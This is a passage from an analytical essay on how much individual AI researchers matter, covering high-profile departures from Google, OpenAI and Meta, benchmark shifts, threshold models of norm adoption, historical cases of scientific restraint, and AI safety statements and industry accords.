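Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, the chatbot company he had co-founded, according to MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026). He stayed for about 22 months. The deal also covered a licence to the company's technology, its investors' shares and the move of some of its other researchers, so only part of the sum was for him. The full sum works out at over $120 million for each month he stayed.

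Other figures are in dispute. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Tulloch, then at Murati's company, a package that could reach $1.5 billion over at least six years. A Meta spokesman called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch joined Meta two months later on terms that neither side has published. Albergotti describes him as one of the industry's highest-paid employees but gives no amount. Earlier that summer Altman had said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a few senior roles came with such sums, which weren't simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta at the time, said he had not received a $100 million signing bonus.

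Even an accurate price would say little about counterfactual impact. An employer cares how much more its money achieves with this person than with the next-best candidate, which is roughly

$$V = C \times g$$

Here C is the yearly spending that the person's decisions affect, and g is the fraction by which they make it more productive than a replacement would. Alphabet has told investors that its capital spending may reach $205 billion this year. If one researcher's choices affect a tenth of that and make it 1% more productive, they are worth about $205 million a year to the company. A 1% difference between two candidates is small, and much of the gain could come from beating a rival to something the rival would have had a few months later, which would make little difference to the field as a whole.

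Some very influential work has cost very little. The Canadian programme that supported Hinton, LeCun and Bengio ran on a small budget, because hardly any company expected to make money from neural networks.

### What investors and company lawyers think

Alphabet's shares closed almost 4% lower on 5 August after the news about Hassabis and Dean, a loss of about $175 billion, according to 虎嗅's *Hassabis卸任，Jeff Dean离职创业，谷歌的军心散了* (2026). The loss isn't a reliable measure of the two men's value. It was the fourth time in six weeks that Alphabet's shares had fallen over AI, and investors may have taken the news as a sign that known problems were worse than they had thought. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, thought the reshuffle didn't mean much, since Kavukcuoglu had been running DeepMind in practice and Dean had reportedly become less central to Gemini.

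Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about the main risks they face, and many warn of key-person risk, the risk that losing certain people would hurt the business. In its annual report for 2023, Meta wrote that it depended on Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, and warned that he took part in dangerous activities such as combat sports. The warning did not mention LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Tesla's annual reports similarly single out Elon Musk. These warnings reflect control of the company more than scientific influence, since Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes. Lawyers can write them without estimating how large the loss would be, and they have good reason to include them, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed.

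### Google before and after its losses

Google is the best case for a before-and-after comparison because it lost the most people and outsiders had been ranking its models all along. The usual measure is the Intelligence Index, in which the firm Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests into one score.

| Date | Google's leading model | Position on the index |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | First at launch |
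| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | First, four points ahead |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Outside the top 15, about 15 points behind |
| Early September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth |

The February lead comes from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the November and August positions from the forecasting company FutureSearch, and the September ranking from Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). On 30 September, eight weeks after Dean left, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon. Google said Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that some employees had found Argon disappointing in internal tests, which Google denied. Within weeks Google had added Gemini 4 Carbon for difficult reasoning and Gemini 4 Hydrogen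 for everyday coding, two of the many releases listed in 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026).

Google appears to have fallen behind while its famous researchers were still there and recovered after they left. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that losing Shazeer, Jumper and Dean was good for Google, but a decline after they left would have been equally weak evidence that losing them was bad.

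The index also changed on 16 June, two days before the news about Shazeer, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Google's engineers say these tasks were their weakest area, so Google's ranking could have fallen that day without any change in its models. The index has since moved to another version, and the 57 points Gemini scored in February can't be compared with a score from November.

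The effect of departures is also hard to judge at other laboratories. Sutskever was one of the people who pushed for OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company released four months after he left. Two years after OpenAI's departures of 2024, its models and Anthropic's still dominated the top of the index. Meta's standing improved after LeCun left, and by September its Muse Spark 1.3 had overtaken every Google model. But LeCun worked on long-term research and doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, so he was never responsible for the quality of Meta's language models. Meta had also spent heavily on hiring for those models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, three weeks after Karpathy arrived and ten days before Jumper announced his move, so neither can have had much to do with it.

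### Why the timing misleads

A model reflects decisions made many months earlier. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before the August reshuffle. By 24 September the model was in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from its main body of data, according to *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu* (Golberg, 2026). Gemini 4 can't show whether Dean's group or Google was right, because Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who left with him, were still technical leaders of Gemini when its training began. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* suggests otherwise. Gemini 4 came about ten months after Gemini 3. At that pace, the first flagship model designed without Dean and Vinyals might appear in the second half of 2027.

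The people who stayed also matter. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years and had started its deep learning team. Google had already made him chief AI architect in June 2025, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Albergotti, 2025, *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*). When a successor has been doing much of the job for a year, the formal handover should change little, and the effect of losing the old leader may have come before he left.

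Increased spending can also hide the effect of a departure. Alphabet's capital spending doubled in a year, so if a departure had made Google's research 5% less productive, the extra computing power could easily have masked the decline.

The most serious problem is that people leave projects that are already in trouble. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, interviewed three current DeepMind employees and a former one. The engineers traced Google's difficulties to the summer of 2025, when it was busy protecting its search business and paid too little attention to coding. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June release date, then one in mid-July, and never came out. The employees attributed the exits to frustration at being behind, offers from rivals and the hope of owning shares in a company about to go public, among other reasons. Others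 resigned over an April agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. The employees also mentioned burnout, and one engineer described 60-hour weeks.

Most of those conditions would have harmed Google's output even if nobody had left, so a comparison that ignores them would overstate the effect of the departures. The engineers gave their account in hindsight, though, and it is incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on agent-based coding in February, so either the neglect had not yet affected performance or rivals improved very quickly in the spring.

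A company's success can also make it hard to judge how much its recruits matter. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists founders of two rival companies and a Microsoft division president among Anthropic's recruits. Anthropic was then worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to go public. These hires were probably more a result of its rise than a cause of it.

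### Lost output

When a researcher leaves, the laboratory loses their work, a rival may gain their knowledge, colleagues may follow them out, and research may change direction.

The evidence on lost output is the weakest. Google's position moved from first to tenth and back towards the front within eight months, so other causes produce far larger swings than any loss we could reasonably expect from one person leaving. Researchers may also leave at convenient moments. Tulloch waited for the Muse launch, which limited the harm to that project and meant that Meta's models would look strong when he left, however much he had contributed.

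Job titles are a poor guide to what a laboratory loses when someone leaves. One engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was very hands-on. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. If the engineer was right, Hassabis influenced Gemini mostly through earlier decisions, such as whom to promote. One of these, putting Jumper in charge of AlphaFold, may have changed more research than daily management could have.

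### Knowledge carried to a rival

Anthropic is the strongest example. Its founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's work on scaling laws. OpenAI had published both papers, so much of what they knew was public, but few people outside OpenAI had trained a model as large as GPT-3, and papers don't describe every failed run. Within about two years Anthropic had a chatbot. Their departure created a second leading laboratory but did not stop OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022.

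Shazeer's case should be similar, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. Companies don't say which employee suggested a design, and laboratories also learn about one another's work without hiring. DeepSeek released a reasoning model soon after OpenAI's first, without recruiting its inventors. When ideas spread that fast, a recruit may save a rival some months of trial and error on each problem, which helps the rival compete but has little effect on the field's long-term development.

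The law affects how current researchers' knowledge is when they join a rival. California's courts refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Such contracts can be valid in Britain, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind was paying some staff there not to join rival laboratories for up to a year. A researcher who waits that long arrives with knowledge that is one generation of models out of date.

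### Colleagues who follow

Dean left with several colleagues. Pichai's note to staff named Sanjay Ghemawat, a senior engineer, as Dean's partner, but Discovery Loop's website also listed Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team. Dean had recruited Vinyals in 2013 after a short exchange of emails, and in his farewell Vinyals said that Dean was now challenging him to take the next step, according to The Next Web. Vinyals's account is rare direct evidence that one departure caused another.

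More often we know only that colleagues went to the same place. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic at about the time Jumper did. He may have persuaded them, but it is equally possible that all three had the same complaints about Google and the same interest in Anthropic's shares. We would need a comparison group like those in the studies of star scientists' deaths to tell these explanations apart.

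After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. This would have been the largest departure from an AI laboratory, but he returned within days. Altman is not a researcher, and many employees also had shares to protect. Still, the threat was enough to reverse the decision, which suggests that a leader's influence over colleagues can matter more than the leader's own work.

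### A change of direction

Researchers who leave a laboratory sometimes take a line of research with them, as may have happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. After Shazeer left in 2024, Character.AI stopped competing to build the largest language models and relied more on other companies' models, although it also cited the cost of training as a reason. Meta, by contrast, had already committed itself to language models and placed LeCun under a new AI chief before he resigned, so his departure was a result of the change in direction.

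DeepMind may be somewhere in between. In The Week's *Google* (2026), a digest of press comment, Arjun Kharpal of CNBC argues that Google is putting more emphasis on making money from AI. The employees who spoke to Nolan saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. The autumn's run of coding tools, voice products and agents fits the employees' view, but many of those products must have been in development before August.

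Researchers who leave a laboratory may steer the field more through the work they start than through the work they leave behind. Discovery Loop aims to build software that proposes experiments, runs them and learns from the results, beginning with machine learning. Le told Wired that it might find a different transformer architecture. Karpathy's group at Anthropic had taken up a closely related goal less than three months earlier. Because the two groups chose the problem so close together, it would probably have attracted people without either of them. LeCun's work on world models seems to depend more on him, since most large laboratories were concentrating on language models when he left.

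Researchers who leave a laboratory may also remain partly dependent on it. Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop, will supply its computing power for the first year, and wants a joint programme of research on machine learning systems. Google has therefore lost four employees but keeps some claim on their ideas and controls the computers they will use to test them.

### What the death studies predict

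After star scientists died, their collaborators' output fell slightly, and only after several years. If the same pattern held at Google, the people who worked most closely with Dean or Shazeer would do slightly weaker work by the end of the decade, but no decline would be visible in 2026. Even if the effect appeared sooner in AI, such a small drop among a few dozen people would be very hard to detect in a company's products.

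A departure differs from a death because a researcher who moves keeps working. Suppose two laboratories each produce 100 units of research a year, and one researcher adds 2 units more than a replacement would at either laboratory.

| Event | Laboratory left | Rival | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher stays | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Researcher dies | 98 | 100 | 2 | 198 |
| Researcher joins the rival | 98 | 102 | 4 | 200 |

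When a researcher moves to a rival laboratory, one laboratory loses what the other gains. In the simplest case, the gap between them changes by twice as much as it would after a death, and the field's total output stays the same. The death studies would therefore overstate the loss to AI research as a whole when someone like Shazeer changes jobs, and understate the effect on competition between the two companies. Total output could rise if the researcher fits better in the new place, or fall if a start-up has too little computing power to use their skills well. Former colleagues can still consult a researcher who has moved, though confidentiality agreements limit what they can discuss.

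Newcomers enter a biologist's subfield after the biologist dies, partly because a feared competitor is gone. An AI researcher who moves to a rival laboratory is still a competitor, and perhaps a better-equipped one, so there is no reason to expect the same effect.

A better test would need moves whose timing the researchers did not choose. In 1985 Michigan's legislators accidentally made noncompete contracts enforceable. The economists Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that the state's inventors then changed jobs about 8% less than inventors in similar states. DeepMind has staff in both Britain and California, so someone with access to its personnel records could compare projects whose members were free to leave at once with projects whose members had to wait. The two offices differ in many other ways, but the waiting period would depend on the law rather than on how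 well the project was going.

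## How safety norms spread when few people lead

A safety norm is a shared expectation among researchers about what precautions to take, or what work not to do or publish. Persuading most researchers to adopt one may not be enough, because a single laboratory can defeat it by ignoring it. Hinton had an easier job with deep networks, since a new method can succeed even if half the field ignores it.

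### The threshold model

People often hold back from doing something they favour until enough others do it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

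Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Changing one person's threshold by 1 shrinks the riot from 100 people to one. The same could happen with a safety test that 100 laboratories would all run if enough others did.

If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less, then

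$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12.2, the riot stops at five or six people, but with 12.3, nearly everyone joins. So we can't tell from a field's behaviour what its members want, and a field that has not adopted a precaution may have many members who would welcome it.

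In this model the instigator's reputation does not matter. What matters is whether a few others are ready to go second and third. But the model also exaggerates how much depends on any one of them. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act slightly unpredictably. Someone with threshold T, in a crowd where L percent have already joined, takes part with probability

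$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m(T-L)}}$$

where a smaller m means more randomness. With m at 0.2, the two people with threshold 2 in Granovetter's broken chain each have a 45% chance of joining after the first window breaks. People with thresholds of 3 and 4 have chances of 40% and 35%, so the riot will probably continue. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the sensitivity to one missing person. It could also start a movement in a group with too few instigators.

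### How large a committed minority must be

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members of a group met in random pairs and each typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who kept using a different one.

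In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

Earlier estimates of the minority needed to change a norm ranged from 10% to 40%, and Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to hold everywhere. Their participants had no stake in either name, whereas a researcher who gives up an experiment may lose a paper or a lead over a rival. But even 10% of a research field is far more than a handful of leaders. The confederates had no more power than anyone else, so the experiment shows what ordinary members can do through persistence but does not measure the influence of famous ones.

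*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied groups whose members gradually came to prefer a different norm. In 96% of the groups, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants could set the penalty for not conforming, they set it too high, and harmful norms survived. The people who started a change tended to be more willing to take risks and more averse to conformity, and a highly cited researcher may have neither trait.

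### Whether influential people matter

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, simulated networks of 10,000 people to test marketing researchers' long-held assumption that a few well-connected people shape everyone else's opinions. Each person switched to a new behaviour once a certain share of their contacts had switched, 18% on average. Well-connected people can be harder to persuade under this rule. With an 18% threshold, someone with five contacts switches after one of them does (1/5 is 20%), but someone with six waits for a second (1/6 is 17%).

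Watts and Dodds defined "influentials" as the top 10% of people by how many others they influenced. When the average person influenced three others, influentials influenced about six, but the waves of adoption they started were barely larger than average. Whether a wave spread depended mainly on how many easily influenced people were connected to one another. Influentials mattered much more when the network was only just able to support a wave. Under these conditions, in a version of the model where influence was very unequal, influentials directly influenced about six times as many people as average but set off waves more than ten times as large.

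These results apply only to informal influence between acquaintances, because Watts and Dodds deliberately left out heads of organisations and people who speak through the media. The results therefore don't cover Hinton, whose warnings reach researchers through the press, or OpenAI's research heads, who control computing power.

Field experiments have found that choosing the right people helps. In *Changing climates of conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) studied 56 schools and, in some of them, encouraged small groups of students to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict. Disciplinary reports fell by 25% (corrected from 30%). The effect was stronger when the group included more students who attracted their schoolmates' attention.

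*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports an experiment with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Some households received 22 months of health education. They were chosen either at random or by asking people to name their friends, a method that tends to find well-connected people. With the friend method, fewer households had to be taught to reach a given level of uptake across a village. But knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, and easy changes spread further than hard ones. If research fields work the same way, prominent scientists can make colleagues aware of a danger more easily than they can get them to give up an experiment.

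### Secrecy over nuclear fission

In early February 1939, weeks after chemists in Berlin reported that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. If splitting uranium released extra neutrons, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible, so Szilard suggested that physicists might agree not to publish. In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams in New York, found the extra neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to ask the journal *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

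Joliot-Curie's group published similar evidence in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard's allies then telegraphed Paris to ask for restraint, and leading British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot-Curie's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had already received reports of related work in Washington. On 22 April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to German government offices about the possible uses of uranium. The Americans published too, and by the end of the year physicists had produced about 100 papers on fission.

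American physicists tried again in 1940 to keep uranium research secret. In June two researchers in Berkeley published the discovery of the first element heavier than uranium, and British physicists protested because it pointed towards a new material for bombs. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. By then Germany had occupied Paris, so physicists in Britain and America had a much stronger reason to agree. This time secrecy held, and some papers stayed unpublished until 1946. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

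### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the danger of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into binding guidelines for the scientists it funded.

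Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the pause. Nobody could have checked every laboratory, but historians have not found a clear violation. One of the leaders, James Watson, had signed the letter but opposed restrictions by the time of the meeting.

The pause was easier to maintain because only a few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, another signatory, supplied the ring of DNA that many of them needed to carry genes into bacteria, and he asked recipients to promise not to use it for the most worrying experiments. The pause also lasted only seven months, so researchers gave up little by obeying it. Later, the NIH could punish researchers who broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and lost research funding as a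 result.

### Heritable gene editing

In March 2015, 18 scientists and other experts writing in *Science* strongly discouraged any attempt to create children with heritable gene edits. The group included Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter. That December, an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to go ahead before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed.

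In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had warned the public. Chinese investigators said he had raised his own money and deliberately avoided oversight. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

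The leaders' message had also become less clear by then. In 2017 a report by the US National Academies said that heritable editing might be acceptable in future under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited it in his defence. After the gene-edited babies were born, Berg and 17 others called for a worldwide moratorium, but Doudna did not sign.

### What made restraint hold

| Attempt | Who could do the work | Who could enforce restraint | Leaders | Result |
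|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Laboratories in several countries | Nobody | Divided | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Fewer outside Germany after the fall of France | Journals, then governments | Mostly agreed | Held |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few laboratories | Suppliers of materials, later funders | Mostly agreed | Held until rules replaced it |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Many laboratories with access to fertility clinics | National regulators, unevenly | Agreed to wait, but not on the conditions | One scientist broke it |

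Berg and Baltimore led both the 1974 and the 2015 appeals, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of leaders from that of circumstances. Both men had won Nobel Prizes in between, so their standing was higher in 2015, yet the later appeal failed. By then editing tools were cheap, and a scientist with his own money did not depend on a funder who cared what Berg and Baltimore thought. The appeal still seems to have restrained most people, since hardly anyone else is known to have tried.

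Having few laboratories, control of funding or materials, and agreement among leaders therefore all seem to help, but four attempts are too few to show which matters most. War explains much of the success in 1940, and an appeal for a short pause is easier to obey than one for a pause with no end date.

Only a handful of companies can do frontier AI research, much as only a few laboratories could do early recombinant DNA work. But the biologists depended on outside funders, while frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so the people who could enforce restraint are mostly the ones who would have to give something up.

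### Two communities concerned with AI's risks

Researchers who worry about AI belong to two communities that work largely apart. AI safety research is mostly about the control of powerful systems, including the risk of catastrophe, while AI ethics research is mostly about fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller (*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2025) studied 6,442 papers on the two subjects from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors by keywords and built a co-authorship network, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

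In one study of safety and ethics researchers, 83.1% of collaborations fell within one camp. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the camps. Those 491 internal links are 83.1% of the total of 591, which leaves no room for links to a third group. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, had used keywords from both subjects. The calculation must either leave these people out or assign each of them to a side, so the 83.1% figure probably describes the less connected half of the network.

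The method also pushes the figure up, because it uses the same papers to assign authors to camps and to identify their collaborators. It always puts two people who write only with each other in the same camp. Some separation is surely real, though, since only about 51% of links would be within a camp if the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors paired up at random.

When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most collaborators, the share of collaborations within one camp rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. They did not test removing 400 authors at random, but that would, on average, delete the same proportion of links within and between camps, leaving the share at about 83%. Well-connected authors therefore seem to connect the camps more than others do, although removing these 400, almost a tenth of the network, changed the share by less than eight percentage points.

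Their claim about bridges is less convincing. They measured how many of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors passed through the best-connected authors. The abstract says 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links, but the table measures authors. They repeated the test after shuffling the safety and ethics labels among authors, and after rewiring the links at random while keeping each author's number of collaborators.

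| Share of routes through the best-connected authors | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 5% of authors carry almost as many routes when the labels are meaningless. They are mostly hubs of the whole network and would connect almost any two groups in it. Roytburg and Miller also say that the top 1%'s routes vanished once they removed 100 authors. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so the removal probably took out all of them, and their routes also vanished in both artificial networks.

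Another of their results complicates the idea of a split, because ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% could reach each other within five steps, compared with 15.0% of ethics pairs and 23.6% of safety pairs.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics can share co-authors without reading each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines 3,555 papers, about half from each field. It finds that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. A language model also scored how far each paper discussed the other field's positions and combined the two fields' concerns. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 59 as bridging the fields. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety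 papers to reject the other field's view of the problem, but fewer than 2% of ethics papers did so.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengaged" as a refusal to talk, but their scoring also gives this label to technical papers that have no reason to mention the other field. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers and the model agreed only moderately at first, and their agreement became substantial after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements. Still, most authors in each field evidently don't address the other, so a norm that leading safety researchers adopt could easily fail to reach ethics researchers, and vice versa.

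### Public statements by AI scientists

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yoshua Bengio and more than 30,000 other people signed it. No laboratory announced a pause in response, and Elon Musk, another signatory, launched his own AI company within months. Roytburg and Miller cite support for the letter as common ground between safety and ethics, but several prominent ethics researchers attacked it at the time for focusing on imagined future systems.

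In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it. The statement did not require anyone to stop doing anything, which probably explains why the heads of three leading laboratories could agree to it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that it could be safe. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, along with more than 100,000 others, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not.

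LeCun signed none of these and has called fears that AI will threaten humanity's existence "complete B.S." He argues that language models are far from human intelligence, and that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. Hinton and Bengio reply that systems may soon become more capable than people, and that nobody knows how to make them pursue only the goals we intend. In Granovetter's terms, researchers who would act only once the field's leaders agreed had not reached their threshold. Those who preferred to carry on as before could cite LeCun, a Turing Award winner.

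AI researchers' opinions on safety seem to have shifted a lot before the famous 2023 statements and hardly at all just after them. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2022 and again in October 2023. The typical respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% both times. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and was 70% in 2023. Different people answered each survey, so the comparison is imperfect.

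Governments may have listened to the scientists' warnings more than researchers did. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, so we can't tell how much the warnings contributed.

The latest statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, targets a single company. On 18 November 2026 it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development.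 The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. It is too early to see any effect, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public has more to lose from a bad reputation than a whole field does.

### Norms set by institutions

An institution can require a practice without persuading anyone that it is worthwhile. In 2018 a group led by the computer scientist Brent Hecht proposed that reviewers should expect authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS, then the largest machine learning conference, told authors to include a statement on broader impacts. This decision by a few organisers changed the content of more than 9,000 submissions in one year.

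Compliance was often superficial. Some authors wrote long discussions, but others wrote that the question didn't apply to them. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist the following year. ICML, another leading conference, began to require impact statements in 2024, but offered authors a ready-made sentence they could use to state that nothing needed highlighting. Authors also write these statements when the research is finished, too late to change it.

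A check at the funding stage seems to work better. At Stanford University, Michael Bernstein and colleagues made researchers discuss their project's risks to society with a panel before they could receive certain AI grants. In a survey after the first year, 58% of participating researchers said this had influenced their project's design. These were self-reports, and the researchers may have wanted to please the organisers. But the panel could hold up their money, much as the NIH could after Asilomar.

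On 29 September 2026, a group of AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

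Companies' record on earlier commitments is a reason for caution about the 2026 accord. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures matched the voluntary commitments that the White House had collected since 2023. The average company received just over half the available points overall, and only 17% for protecting model weights from theft. Companies may do more than they disclose, so these scores could understate their compliance. The accord has deadlines and outside auditors, which should make failures easier to spot. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the accord does not make any of its promises compulsory.

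Only a few people need to agree for such an accord to take effect. If the heads of these companies keep their promises, they will change working conditions for many of the researchers who build frontier models, including those who think the risks are exaggerated. This influence comes from the executives' positions and is easy to reverse, because a later chief executive can abandon a voluntary commitment that employees never came to believe in.

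### The dismissals at OpenAI

*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that moving first often puts people at a disadvantage, even when others share their reasons to change. A dispute at OpenAI shows how an employer can affect that disadvantage. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

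The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

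Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has good reasons to protect confidential information, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But the effect on the remaining researchers depends on what they believe happened. If they think the three lost their jobs for talking to an evaluator, fewer of them will want to raise concerns, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The company could then have the internal safety team that the September accord requires, but its members would be reluctant to tell an outside auditor what they know.

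## Using concentration to forecast where capabilities will come from

If a few people produce most of the key advances in AI, watching them should reveal where the next advance will come from. To do this, a forecaster would have to list researchers in advance, based on their past work. The list would have to include the people behind the next important capability and still be short, because a list of everyone in the field would always include them.

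Concentration alone isn't enough to make such a list. It means that an advance probably came from a member of a small group, but a forecaster needs to know how likely a given member is to produce an advance, and that probability can still be very low.

### Predicting a scientist's best work

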